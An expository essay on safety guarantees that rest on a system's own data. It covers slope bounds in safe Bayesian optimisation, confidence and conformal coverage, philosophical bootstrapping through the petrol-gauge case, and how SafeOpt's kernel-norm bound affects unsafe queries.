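# Safety guarantees that rest on the system's own data

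## What a safety guarantee says, and how data can enter it

A safety guarantee, or certificate, is a claim that some quantity stays within a stated bound if stated assumptions hold. The quantity might be an error rate or the chance that a machine injures someone. The assumptions describe parts of the world that nobody has measured, such as how fast a function can change between two readings or how often a monitor misses a failure. In the simplest case, an engineer supplies them. But when a system learns while it operates, often no engineer knows the numbers, so designers may let the system estimate them from its own observations. An assumption estimated this way is called a data-derived assumption. It becomes a problem when the system uses a guarantee based on that assumption to decide what it may safely observe next.

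### A slope estimated too early

Suppose an unknown function $f$ on $[0,1]$ scores how well each setting $x$ works, and the system may query a setting only if $f(x) \ge 0$. Such problems are common. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) mentions tuning a robot's controller, where a bad setting can wreck the robot, and automated deep brain stimulation, where a bad setting can hurt the patient.

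Suppose the system starts with two points known to be safe, $x=0$ and $x=0.1$. It measures both without noise and gets $f(0)=1$ and $f(0.1)=0.95$. The function fell by 0.05 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 0.5, and the system assumes that the function is no steeper than this anywhere. Under that assumption, $f(1)$ is at least $0.95 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, so the system certifies the whole interval as safe.

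In fact $f$ keeps its gentle slope only until $x=0.4$, where it equals 0.8. From there it falls with slope 10, reaches zero at $x=0.48$ and is unsafe beyond that point. If the system explores in steps of 0.1, its readings at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all fit a slope of 0.5. The next reading, at 0.5, is $-0.2$, so the first observation to contradict the estimate is also the first unsafe query.

A second system has the same two readings, but its designers also specify beforehand that the slope is at most 10. From $f(0.1)=0.95$ it can certify safety only up to $0.1 + 0.95/10 = 0.195$. It queries that point, gets 0.9025, and certifies up to about 0.285. Further queries take it to 0.371, then 0.452, then 0.48, where it stops permanently. It never makes an unsafe query, although it had no information about where the drop was.

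Both systems needed the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the largest rate at which the function's value can change as its input changes. Formally, $L$ is a valid bound on this constant if $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,|x-x'|$ for every pair of inputs. The second system certified any $x'$ for which $f(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge 0$ at some $x$ already measured. Fiedler and colleagues prove that a slightly more general rule is safe, one that also subtracts $E$, a known bound on the size of the measurement noise. The proof is a short induction. The starting points are safe by assumption, and each new point is close enough to a measured one that $f$ cannot fall below the threshold there. The guarantee is deterministic, but it requires a valid $L$ from the beginning. The paper rules out estimating $L$ from data where every violation is harmful, because the estimate takes queries "which in turn already need to be safe".

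### What the 95 per cent refers to

Nothing in the slope example was random. When measurements are noisy, or a test covers only a sample of cases, a guarantee holds with some probability, and we need to know what that probability ranges over.

The confidence level $1-\delta$ is the probability, over repeated draws of the data, that the guarantee holds. An interval "covers" the true value when it contains it, and coverage is the probability or frequency with which that happens. Textbook calculations usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each observation is a fresh draw from one fixed source.

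"With probability 95 per cent" describes the procedure for computing bounds from data. If we kept the unknown function fixed and repeated the procedure many times, each time with a new noisy dataset, at least 95 per cent of the runs should give correct bounds. This does not mean that the one dataset in hand has a 95 per cent chance of having given correct bounds.

The difference can be large. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) describes rescuers looking for a 10-metre submersible whose hatch is at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random places along the hull. Reporting the stretch between them is a valid 50 per cent procedure, because each bubble is equally likely to come up on either side of the hatch, so the two straddle it half the time. But if the bubbles surface more than 5 metres apart, that stretch must contain the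 hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, it contains the hatch only about 5 per cent of the time. The rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, so for them 50 per cent is the wrong number in both cases.

Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1937 and meant the theory to control how often people go wrong in the long run. Asked whether the true value lies in one particular computed interval with the stated probability, he wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

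Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, thinks this reading is too strict. Doctors routinely attach probabilities to things that have already happened. Suppose a flu test detects 75 per cent of infections and correctly clears 98 per cent of the uninfected, in an area where 10 per cent of people have flu. A positive result then means an 81 per cent chance of flu, even though the patient already either has it or doesn't. Lee concludes that standard theory allows more after-the-fact probability statements than the textbooks admit. That seems right, but the 81 per cent depends on the 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of people had flu, the same positive result would mean a chance of about 27 per cent. The after-the-fact probability requires a fact from outside the test, in this case the local flu rate, and a system working only from its own records may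 not have such a fact.

A more basic limit for safety is that a confidence level does not account for wrong assumptions. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), a guide to common misreadings, the 95 per cent describes how often the intervals contain the true value in the long run only if all the assumptions behind them are correct. The other 5 per cent allows for unlucky samples but not for a wrong slope, and raising the confidence level to 99.9 per cent would not account for that error either.

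### Averages over people and places

A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for a particular person. Average coverage is calculated over many units, inputs or time steps together, whereas unit-by-unit coverage, which statisticians call conditional coverage, has to hold for each one. If prediction sets always contain the right answer at nine of ten equally busy clinics and never at the tenth, their average coverage is 90 per cent, but patients at the tenth clinic get no benefit from it.

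The standard example is conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past cases (the calibration data) to turn a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that because this guarantee holds on average, an unusual calibration sample could still produce sets that miss nearly all future outcomes. The guarantee also allows one subgroup to get systematically poor coverage while another gets more than it needs.

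More data reduce the risk from an unusual calibration sample. For i.i.d. data without ties, the book gives the exact distribution of the coverage from a single calibration sample. With 99 calibration points and a 90 per cent target, that coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a disastrous sample is very unlikely. More data of the same kind do not by themselves fix poor coverage in a subgroup. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, note that exact coverage for every individual input is impossible in general without strong assumptions about the distribution. They instead detect failures by training a classifier to predict which cases the sets will miss. If the classifier beats a constant guess on fresh cases, coverage is uneven, but coverage may be uneven even if it doesn't, because the method gives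 only a lower bound on the unevenness.

### Three ways to use data

People who object to a system "relying on its own data" can have quite different things in mind, and some of them are harmless.

**A system can use its data to estimate a quantity inside fixed assumptions.** This is ordinary inference. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example for systems whose state changes over time. The learner begins with a declared set $U_0$ of all the laws of motion that might be true. Each observed trajectory eliminates the candidates that disagree with it, leaving smaller sets $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ The learner may start the system only from a state that is safe under every remaining candidate, so the permitted region grows as candidates are eliminated. If $U_0$ contains the true law, exact observations never eliminate it, so every permitted start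 is safe. The second system in the slope example works this way, with $U_0$ containing all functions whose slope never exceeds 10.

**Choosing the assumptions.** Here the data determine $U_0$, the model or the question. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews how classical methods lose their stated coverage when the statistical question depends on the data. In an exercise from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, an analyst picks whichever of two ready-made models has the lower error on the calibration data, then uses the same data to set the width of its prediction intervals. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, because the selection favours a model whose error on those points happens to be lower than its error on new data.

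The usual remedy is to test a model on held-out data, meaning observations that were not used to fit it. One part of the data is used to select the model and the other is used for inference. *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (2025) notes that this reduces statistical power, because the first part is used only for selection.

**Choosing which data come next.** A clinical trial may use its results so far to move patients towards the treatment that looks better, or to stop early. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) warns that such adaptivity can undermine the usual confidence intervals, though its effect disappears in some practical settings. Other intervals stay valid no matter when the experimenter decides to stop. The second system in the slope example chose every query based on earlier readings without harm, because its assumption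 did not change.

The serious problem arises when a system chooses its assumptions from the data and also uses those assumptions to choose what data to collect next. Held-out data are then much less useful as a check, because they come from the same explored region as the fitted data, and the danger lies outside that region. Suppose the first system had set aside its reading at $x=0.3$ to test its slope estimate. The estimate would have passed that test and any other test on points to the left of 0.4.

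Better sampling would help if the system could sample freely. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from points drawn uniformly over the whole domain, and show that the estimate becomes a valid bound after finitely many draws. This is useful for ordinary optimisation, but in the slope example more than half of such draws would land beyond 0.48. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that even with free sampling, data give only a lower bound on the constant unless they include every point, and safety needs an upper bound.

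### Three questions for any such guarantee

Anyone who receives a guarantee that rests partly on the system's own data can ask:

1. What does it promise, and over which randomness? (Every query, or queries on average? This dataset, or datasets in general?)
2. What must still be taken as true, without proof from the data, once the data have done their work? This is the remaining assumption.
3. If that assumption is false, would anything show it before harm is done?

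Both systems in the slope example guarantee that no query will be unsafe, and neither guarantee involves chance. They differ in what their guarantees rest on. One relies on its designers' statement that the slope never exceeds 10, while the other assumes that the steepest slope seen so far is the steepest there is. Its readings suggest this but cannot prove it.

The second system does no better than the first on the third question. If the slope beyond 0.4 had been 50, the second system would still have moved from 0.371 to 0.452 and measured a value of about $-1.8$, with no earlier sign of trouble. A bound supplied from outside is only as reliable as the reasons for it. The first system could have detected the steep slope in time, because any reading between 0.4 and 0.48 would have revealed it harmlessly. But its certificate already covered the whole interval, so there was no reason for it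 to take small steps there.

### Where the remaining assumptions come from

A safety guarantee has to assume something about the system. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that if the learner knows nothing about the dynamics, then for any starting state one can imagine a law of motion that quickly carries the system out of the safe region. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that learn by trial and error, where no policy can count as safe without some assumed structure in the dynamics. The slope example needed its starting points for the same reason, since somebody had to know that $x=0$ was safe before the first measurement.

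The debatable points, then, are which assumptions remain and what supports them. For a slope bound, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, either of which can supply a number without any risky queries. Vignola and colleagues allow the starting model to come from a simulator or an existing dataset if the user can also bound how far that model departs from reality. They measure this gap with a smoothness norm. Their scheme can use data, including data about the system itself, but the bound on the gap still needs a source.

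*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) formally assumes that the Lipschitz constant is known, but recommends using this constant partly because it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than a smoothness norm. If a user estimates it from the explorer's own early readings, the proof is still correct, but it applies only if the estimate happens to be high enough.

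## A gauge checked against its own readings

When the system in the slope example took more readings on the gentle stretch, each one seemed to support its slope estimate. Philosophers have studied a simpler form of this mistake since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne and her petrol gauge. They call it bootstrapping, which means using premises supplied by a source to argue that the source itself is reliable.

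Roxanne's gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think either that it works or that it doesn't. She can't see into the tank. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons each time she looks at the dashboard:

1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "full".
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the tank.

On some days the gauge reads a half or a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After many days she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, so she concludes the gauge is reliable. Hardly anyone thinks she is entitled to this conclusion, but it is surprisingly hard to say where she went wrong.

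### Why every step looks permissible

Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows it is reliable. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so by the same rule she is justified in believing that the tank is full. It follows logically that the reading matches the tank's level. After a long run of such matches, she concludes by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable.

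Induction can't be the only problem. Titelbaum changes the story so that Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single "match" then lets her deduce, without induction, that it is always right.

Other theories have the same problem. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it arises whenever a theory lets a source give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. He called the result easy knowledge. In one of Cohen's examples, which Melchior repeats in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and deduces that it isn't a white table under red light. The deduction is valid, but the person hasn't checked whether the light is red.

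One way out is to reject closure, the principle that anyone justified in believing some premises is also justified in believing whatever they jointly entail. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, shows that this would be awkward, because Roxanne would believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full while keeping an open mind about whether the reading is correct. He finds it just as awkward for her to believe that ten readings in a row were correct but not that the gauge is reliable, since a gauge that read at random would almost never get ten right. He argues that if her beliefs about the tank are justified, so are her beliefs that the readings are correct and that the gauge is reliable. So her mistake must be believing the readings in the first place.

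### What ten agreements are worth

Some arithmetic supports Barnett. Suppose the gauge has four marks: a quarter, a half, three quarters and full. A working gauge is always right, while a broken one shows a random mark and so matches the tank one time in four. Roxanne starts out 50 per cent confident that hers works.

Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the gauge works, $B$ the hypothesis that it is broken, and $A$ the fact that her notebook shows ten agreements. She fills in the column for the tank by copying the column for the gauge, so the agreements are certain either way: $P(A\mid R)=P(A\mid B)=1$. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

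$$P(R\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(A\mid R)\,P(R)+P(A\mid B)\,P(B)}=\frac{1\times 0.5}{1\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}=0.5.$$

Her confidence should stay at 50 per cent, even after ten thousand agreements. The readings might contain a clue, for instance if the gauge jumped from a quarter to full overnight in a locked garage. Titelbaum rules this out by supposing that her brother drives the car or partly refills it before each reading, so she can't expect any pattern.

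Now suppose she compares the gauge with a dipstick ten times. The dipstick is an independent check, meaning it gives evidence about the gauge that does not rely on the gauge. A working gauge will match the dipstick all ten times, while a broken one will do so with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. If all ten match, her confidence that the gauge works should rise from 50 per cent to about 99.9999 per cent. Even a driver who started with one chance in a thousand that the gauge worked should end up at about 99.9 per cent.

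The notebook might show the same ten readings and ten ticks in both cases. But a broken gauge would almost certainly have produced some crosses when checked against the dipstick.

Barnett argues that Roxanne's confidence in a single reading should equal the gauge's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Here that is $0.5\times 100\% + 0.5\times 25\% = 62.5\%$, provided the four fuel levels were equally likely beforehand. The chance that all ten readings were right is $0.5 + 0.5\times(1/4)^{10}$, which is almost exactly the 50 per cent chance that the gauge works. So she can't be confident in her track record unless she is already confident in the gauge.

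A reading can even make a premise more probable while making a conclusion that the premise entails less probable. Wright (2012), in *Warrant transmission and entitlement*, calls this C-lowering, and it happens to Roxanne. If the tank is full, the gauge is not wrongly reading "full". Before she looks, that conclusion is about 91 per cent probable, mostly because the gauge will probably show some other mark. When she sees "full", the probability that the tank is full rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, but the probability that the gauge is not wrongly reading "full" falls to 62.5 per cent.

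### Must she know that the gauge works first?

Cohen's 2002 paper centres on the principle, which he labels KR, that a source can give you knowledge only if you know it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that KR is too weak, because someone reasoning as Roxanne does could satisfy it by gaining knowledge from the gauge and knowledge of its reliability at the same time. To rule out her reasoning, the principle has to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she gets any knowledge from it.

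The stronger requirement stops Roxanne at her first belief about the tank, but it may stop everyone else too. Melchior illustrates this with thermometers. To learn the temperature from one thermometer, you must already know that it is reliable. You might learn that from a second thermometer, but then you need a third to check the second. Nobody has endless thermometers, so either people know nothing or they accept some source without first proving it reliable. Ancient sceptics raised the same difficulty, known as the problem of the criterion.

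Philosophers have tried several ways to stop the regress. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, thinks that requiring prior knowledge of reliability makes knowledge too intellectual. *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019) proposes that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable depend on each other, with neither coming first. Wright suggested in 2004 that we are entitled to trust basic faculties such as perception without evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may show only that trusting them is practical, since we can't inquire into anything otherwise. These replies all concern perception and memory, and it would be odd to claim a default entitlement to trust a petrol gauge.

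The regress is also less of a threat for instruments, because two instruments can be compared before either has been shown to be reliable. Suppose Roxanne gives the gauge and the dipstick each a 50 per cent chance of working, and a broken one reads at random, independently of the other. At the start there is a 25 per cent chance that both work. If even one is broken, they will agree only a quarter of the time, so ten agreements in a row raise the chance that both work to more than 99.999 per cent. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* builds a theory of justification on this kind of comparison, requiring that a method be reliable and also fit well enough with the person's other methods. It argues that people can test a method only against other methods.

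The calculation depends on the two instruments failing independently. A problem like the one in Melchior's regress arises here, because someone with two thermometers may be unable to rule out that both are wrong by the same amount. Suppose Roxanne gives a 1 per cent chance to a fault of this kind, perhaps because the same workshop marked both instruments for the wrong tank. After ten agreements that chance rises to nearly 4 per cent, since the agreements have ruled out most of the other possibilities, and further agreements will never reduce it. The same worry arises when one language model grades another.

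### Two rules against bootstrapping

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule in 2010 he calls "no feedback". Roughly, conclusions drawn from your evidence may not support a further conclusion more strongly than the evidence itself does. Roxanne's evidence is a list of gauge readings, which leaves the gauge's reliability at 50 per cent. Her beliefs about the tank come from the same list, so under the rule they can't raise that figure.

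Briesen explains in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* how this could help reliabilists. They can say that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, because a person can apply it to good and bad gauges alike and often ends up with a false belief. Vogel had asked how reliable steps could add up to an unreliable process. Under Weisberg's rule, the failure is in the final induction. Reliabilists still have to say which description of Roxanne's reasoning to use when judging its reliability, since "bootstrapping" and "careful induction" both fit. Briesen replies that they face this problem for every belief anyway.

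Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's ban is too sweeping and that milder restrictions are enough to stop Roxanne's bootstrapping. The ban seems right to me as a limit on final probabilities only in the sense that a full Bayesian calculation would never break it.

It is harder to apply than it sounds, though, because once someone writes "tank full on Monday" in the notebook without its source, nobody can tell that the entry came from the gauge.

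Titelbaum's rule concerns the investigation as a whole. He starts from the old idea that if an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either, and defines a no-lose investigation of a claim by three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
- She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for denying it.
- She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

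He argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification will not allow any investigation like this. In his main example, a king hears an unreliable rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, so every tale is true, but the king has learned nothing because he ordered the favourable evidence himself.

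Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because I know that I am conscious even though the process by which I know it could never return the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that whenever I could investigate the question, I already had justification for the answer, so the first condition fails.

Probability theory contains a version of his rule. For any possible result $E$ of a test,

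$$P(R)=P(E)\,P(R\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(R\mid \text{not }E).$$

The starting probability is an average of the probabilities after each result, so a result can raise it only if another result could have lowered it. The equation also covers tests that could fail but are very unlikely to, which the three conditions don't rule out. Passing such a test can raise the probability only slightly.

### Asking a source about itself

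Bootstrapping is not the only circular way to check a source. A person can also simply ask the source whether it is reliable, which Barnett calls self-verification. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, and asks him whether he is a knight. A knight will say yes, and a fool will say yes half the time. When he says yes, the probability that he is a knight is

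$$\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\tfrac23.$$

So Carol has learned something, because a fool might have said no. But she has learned less than she would from his answer about something else. If the same islander tells her that a second islander is a knight, and that was also an even bet, she should be 75 per cent confident that it is true. The difference is that a fool who answers wrongly about himself always errs in his own favour.

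Barnett concludes that using a questionable source to judge its own reliability is no less legitimate than using it to judge anything else. The mistake, on any subject, is to give its answers more credit than its expected reliability warrants. This can happen even with a source known to be good. Charles knows that his barometer is either 95 per cent reliable or perfect, and thinks the two equally likely, so he should be 97.5 per cent confident in each reading. If he instead treats every reading as certain, then after a hundred days he will credit the barometer with a flawless record and conclude, without good evidence, that it is perfect.

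Barnett's account seems the most useful of these diagnoses because it gives an amount of trust, where the others give a prohibition. But the amount depends on which faults were considered beforehand. Suppose the island also has knaves, who always answer wrongly, and the three types are equally likely. A knave asked whether he is a knight will also say yes. An islander who says yes therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being a knight, 40 per cent of being a knave and 20 per cent of being a fool. His expected reliability is 50 per cent, the same as before he answered.

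### Is some circularity harmless?

William Alston, who introduced the term "epistemic circularity", thought that people can't avoid it when they defend their most basic sources of belief. Any evidence that sense perception is reliable, for example, comes at some point from sense perception. He argued that such evidence can still justify trusting perception, provided perception is in fact reliable. But he acknowledged that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. If it is reliable, its track record can show that it is, so the argument doesn't help someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

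Melchior reports that Michael Bergmann considers bootstrapping harmful when the person doubts the source or ought to, and benign when nobody does or should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Roxanne fits this distinction awkwardly, because she doesn't doubt her gauge and is merely ignorant about it. The dispute matters less for safety, because anyone who asks for a certificate is already questioning the source, and Bergmann agrees that the source's own record is not enough in that situation.

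Roxanne's guarantee does worst on one of the three questions that apply to any guarantee, the question of what must still be assumed, because she has to assume what she set out to prove.

### Glymour's bootstrap

Twenty years before Vogel, the philosopher Clark Glymour used the word "bootstrap" for a legitimate way of testing theories. Scientists usually need one part of a theory to test another, because their instruments don't measure everything the theory mentions. Glymour's 1980 account allows this, and even allows a hypothesis to be used in its own test, as long as the same calculations could have counted against the hypothesis if the data had been different.

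A gas law shows how the condition works. For a fixed quantity of gas, $pV=kT$, where $p$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $T$ temperature and $k$ an unknown constant. A chemist measures a pressure of 100 kilopascals, a volume of 2 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvin. From the law, she calculates $k=2/3$. If she then uses the law and this $k$ to "predict" the pressure she has just measured, she will get agreement whatever the readings were, just as Roxanne does. But if she squeezes the gas to 1 litre at the same temperature, the law predicts 200 kilopascals. The pressure meter might show 150 instead, so this second measurement could refute the law even though she used the law to calculate $k$.

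Glymour's condition separates tests from non-tests but does not grade them. *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative* (Douven and Meijs, 2006) extends the account to give degrees of confirmation. In *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, Christensen (1990) argues that the account fails to explain which evidence is relevant to which hypothesis, even after Glymour's revisions, and that similar repairs would fail too. His objection counts against the condition as a full theory of evidence, but the condition can still serve as a minimum requirement, which Roxanne's notebook does not meet.

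### Checks that can refute but barely confirm

Roxanne can test the gauge without buying a dipstick. She can park the car, leave the tank alone and read the gauge ten times in ten minutes. The fuel level hasn't changed, so a working gauge will show the same mark each time. If the readings differ, she knows the gauge is faulty, using only those readings and the fact that nobody touched the tank.

If the readings agree, how much she learns depends on which faults she suspected. A gauge that shows a random mark each time will show the same one ten times in a row with probability $(1/4)^9$, or about one in 262,000, while a stuck gauge will do so every time. The table gives the chance of a perfect result from each kind of check, assuming the fuel level varies at random between dipstick comparisons.

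| Check | Gauge works | Gauge reads at random | Gauge has stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten entries copied from the gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten readings in a parked car | 1 | about 1 in 262,000 | 1 |
| Ten comparisons with a dipstick | 1 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |

Suppose she begins with a 50 per cent chance that the gauge works, 45 per cent that it has stuck and 5 per cent that it reads at random. A single discrepancy in the parked car would reduce the first figure to zero. Perfect agreement raises it only to $0.50/0.95$, about 53 per cent, and a thousand more readings would not raise it further. If she had instead given 45 per cent to random readings and 5 per cent to sticking, perfect agreement would have raised it to about 91 per cent. So the value of a pass depends on how common the undetectable faults are, and the parked car gives her no information about that.

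The same limit applies to human senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if vision went wrong at random, it would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs and people would notice. A systematic error may produce no inconsistencies. In *Bootstrapping*, Cohen describes someone to whom red things always look green. That person could test their colour vision against itself indefinitely and never find a problem.

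The more detailed a record is, the more chances there are to find a contradiction in it, as when a witness describes a whole evening. Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, distinguishes between trusting a witness because he says he is reliable, which is dogmatic, and judging him critically by a large body of his testimony, which can be benign. Roxanne could likewise use what she knows about her car. If it burns a quarter of a tank every hundred miles, the gauge should drop by one mark over that distance, so she could detect a stuck gauge. But on most journeys a gauge that reads a quarter of a tank too high would also drop by one mark, and she would find that fault when the engine stopped with the needle still at a quarter.

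## Exploration that estimates its own smoothness bound

Engineers who tune real machines face a harder version of the slope example, because their readings are noisy and each one takes time and wears the machine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for this problem, and tried it on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a number that limits how rough the unknown function can be. Users have mostly guessed this number or left it out. More recently, some researchers have proposed that the system estimate it while exploring, which raises the same question as Roxanne's gauge about whether readings from the safe region can show how the function behaves outside it.

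### How SafeOpt decides what is safe

SafeOpt looks for the input $x$ with the highest value $f(x)$, and may query only inputs where $f(x)\ge h$, a threshold set in advance. It starts from at least one input known to be safe. It models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. It usually equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Given the readings so far, the model estimates $f(x)$ at every input by a mean $\mu(x)$, with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that is small near past readings and large far from them.

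Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every input, compute the interval $\mu(x)\pm\beta\,\sigma(x)$ and keep only the part that overlaps with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call its ends $\ell(x)$ and $u(x)$.
2. Add $x'$ to the safe set if some $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$, where $L$ is a bound on the slope.
3. Within the safe set, mark the inputs that could still be the best one, meaning those whose upper end $u(x)$ is at least as high as every lower end.
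4. Also mark the inputs that could enlarge the safe set if $f$ turned out to be as high as $u(x)$ there.
5. Query the marked input with the widest interval and update the model.

Suppose $h=0$ and $L=2$, and the model gives some safe input a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\beta=2$, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.4, so SafeOpt certifies every input within a distance of 0.2. With $\beta=5$, the lower end is 0.1 and the distance shrinks to 0.05. If $\beta$ is too small, SafeOpt may certify unsafe inputs, and if it is too large, SafeOpt may never leave its starting point.

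A valid $\beta$ guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $f$ lies inside its interval at every input in every round, so no query is unsafe. The probability is over the measurement noise. The function $f$ is unknown but fixed, and the guarantee is meant to hold for each function that meets the assumptions.

### The norm inside β

Fiedler and colleagues give a formula for $\beta$ that a computer can evaluate:

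$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}.$$

In the second term, which allows for noise, $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance the model assumes, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs queried so far. The first term, $B$, must be at least $\|f\|_k$, the norm of $f$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

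An RKHS is a collection of functions built by adding up copies of the kernel, each with its own centre and weight, together with the limits of such sums. If $f=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, then

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

This norm measures roughness as well as size. If two inputs are close enough that the kernel between them is 0.9, the smallest norm of a function that equals 1 at both is $\sqrt{2/1.9}$, about 1.03. If the function must equal 1 at one input and $-1$ at the other, the smallest norm rises to $\sqrt{2/0.1}$, about 4.47, because the function has to change sharply over a short distance. More generally, $|f(x)-f(x')|\le \|f\|_k\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}$, so a bound on the norm limits how fast $f$ can change, much as a slope bound does.

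Finding a number for $B$ is difficult. Fiedler and colleagues go through the known ways of characterising the norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For some kernels, for example, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps intuition, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether $B$ should be 5 or 50 for a particular robot. Guessing high doesn't help either, because it is unclear what counts as high and an excessive $B$ stops exploration.

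Newer methods often still assume a known bound. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes one on the norm of every component of the unknown dynamics, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the worst-case model error in a general setting.

### What a wrong bound does

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used the formula for $\beta$. Instead, the user typically set $\beta$ to 2, or sometimes to 3 or 4. To test whether intervals with $\beta=2$ contain the function, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. On average, the function fell outside its intervals for at least one input in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the number of failures varied widely between functions.

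They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. When they used the formula, the guaranteed failure rate was at most 1 per cent. On the function where the shortcut did worst, $\beta=2$ led to unsafe queries in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs. The formula led to none with the correct norm of 10, but with a wrong norm of 2.5 it led to unsafe queries in 1,338 runs. The table also gives the averages and the share of runs in which the method never started exploring. Final performance is how far the function's value at the best input found had risen from the threshold towards the true maximum. The last row is for LoSBO, their own alternative.

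| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt had a correct slope bound in all of these runs, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the test function and added 10 per cent. The unsafe queries therefore came from intervals that were too narrow.

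The row for $B=2.5$ is the most worrying. Its average failure rate is below the promised 1 per cent, and it explores better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Someone who used this bound on many different machines and counted the failures would see nothing wrong, but on one of the functions it fails in more than 13 per cent of runs. The correct bound leaves 30 per cent of runs stuck at the start, which gives users a reason to lower it.

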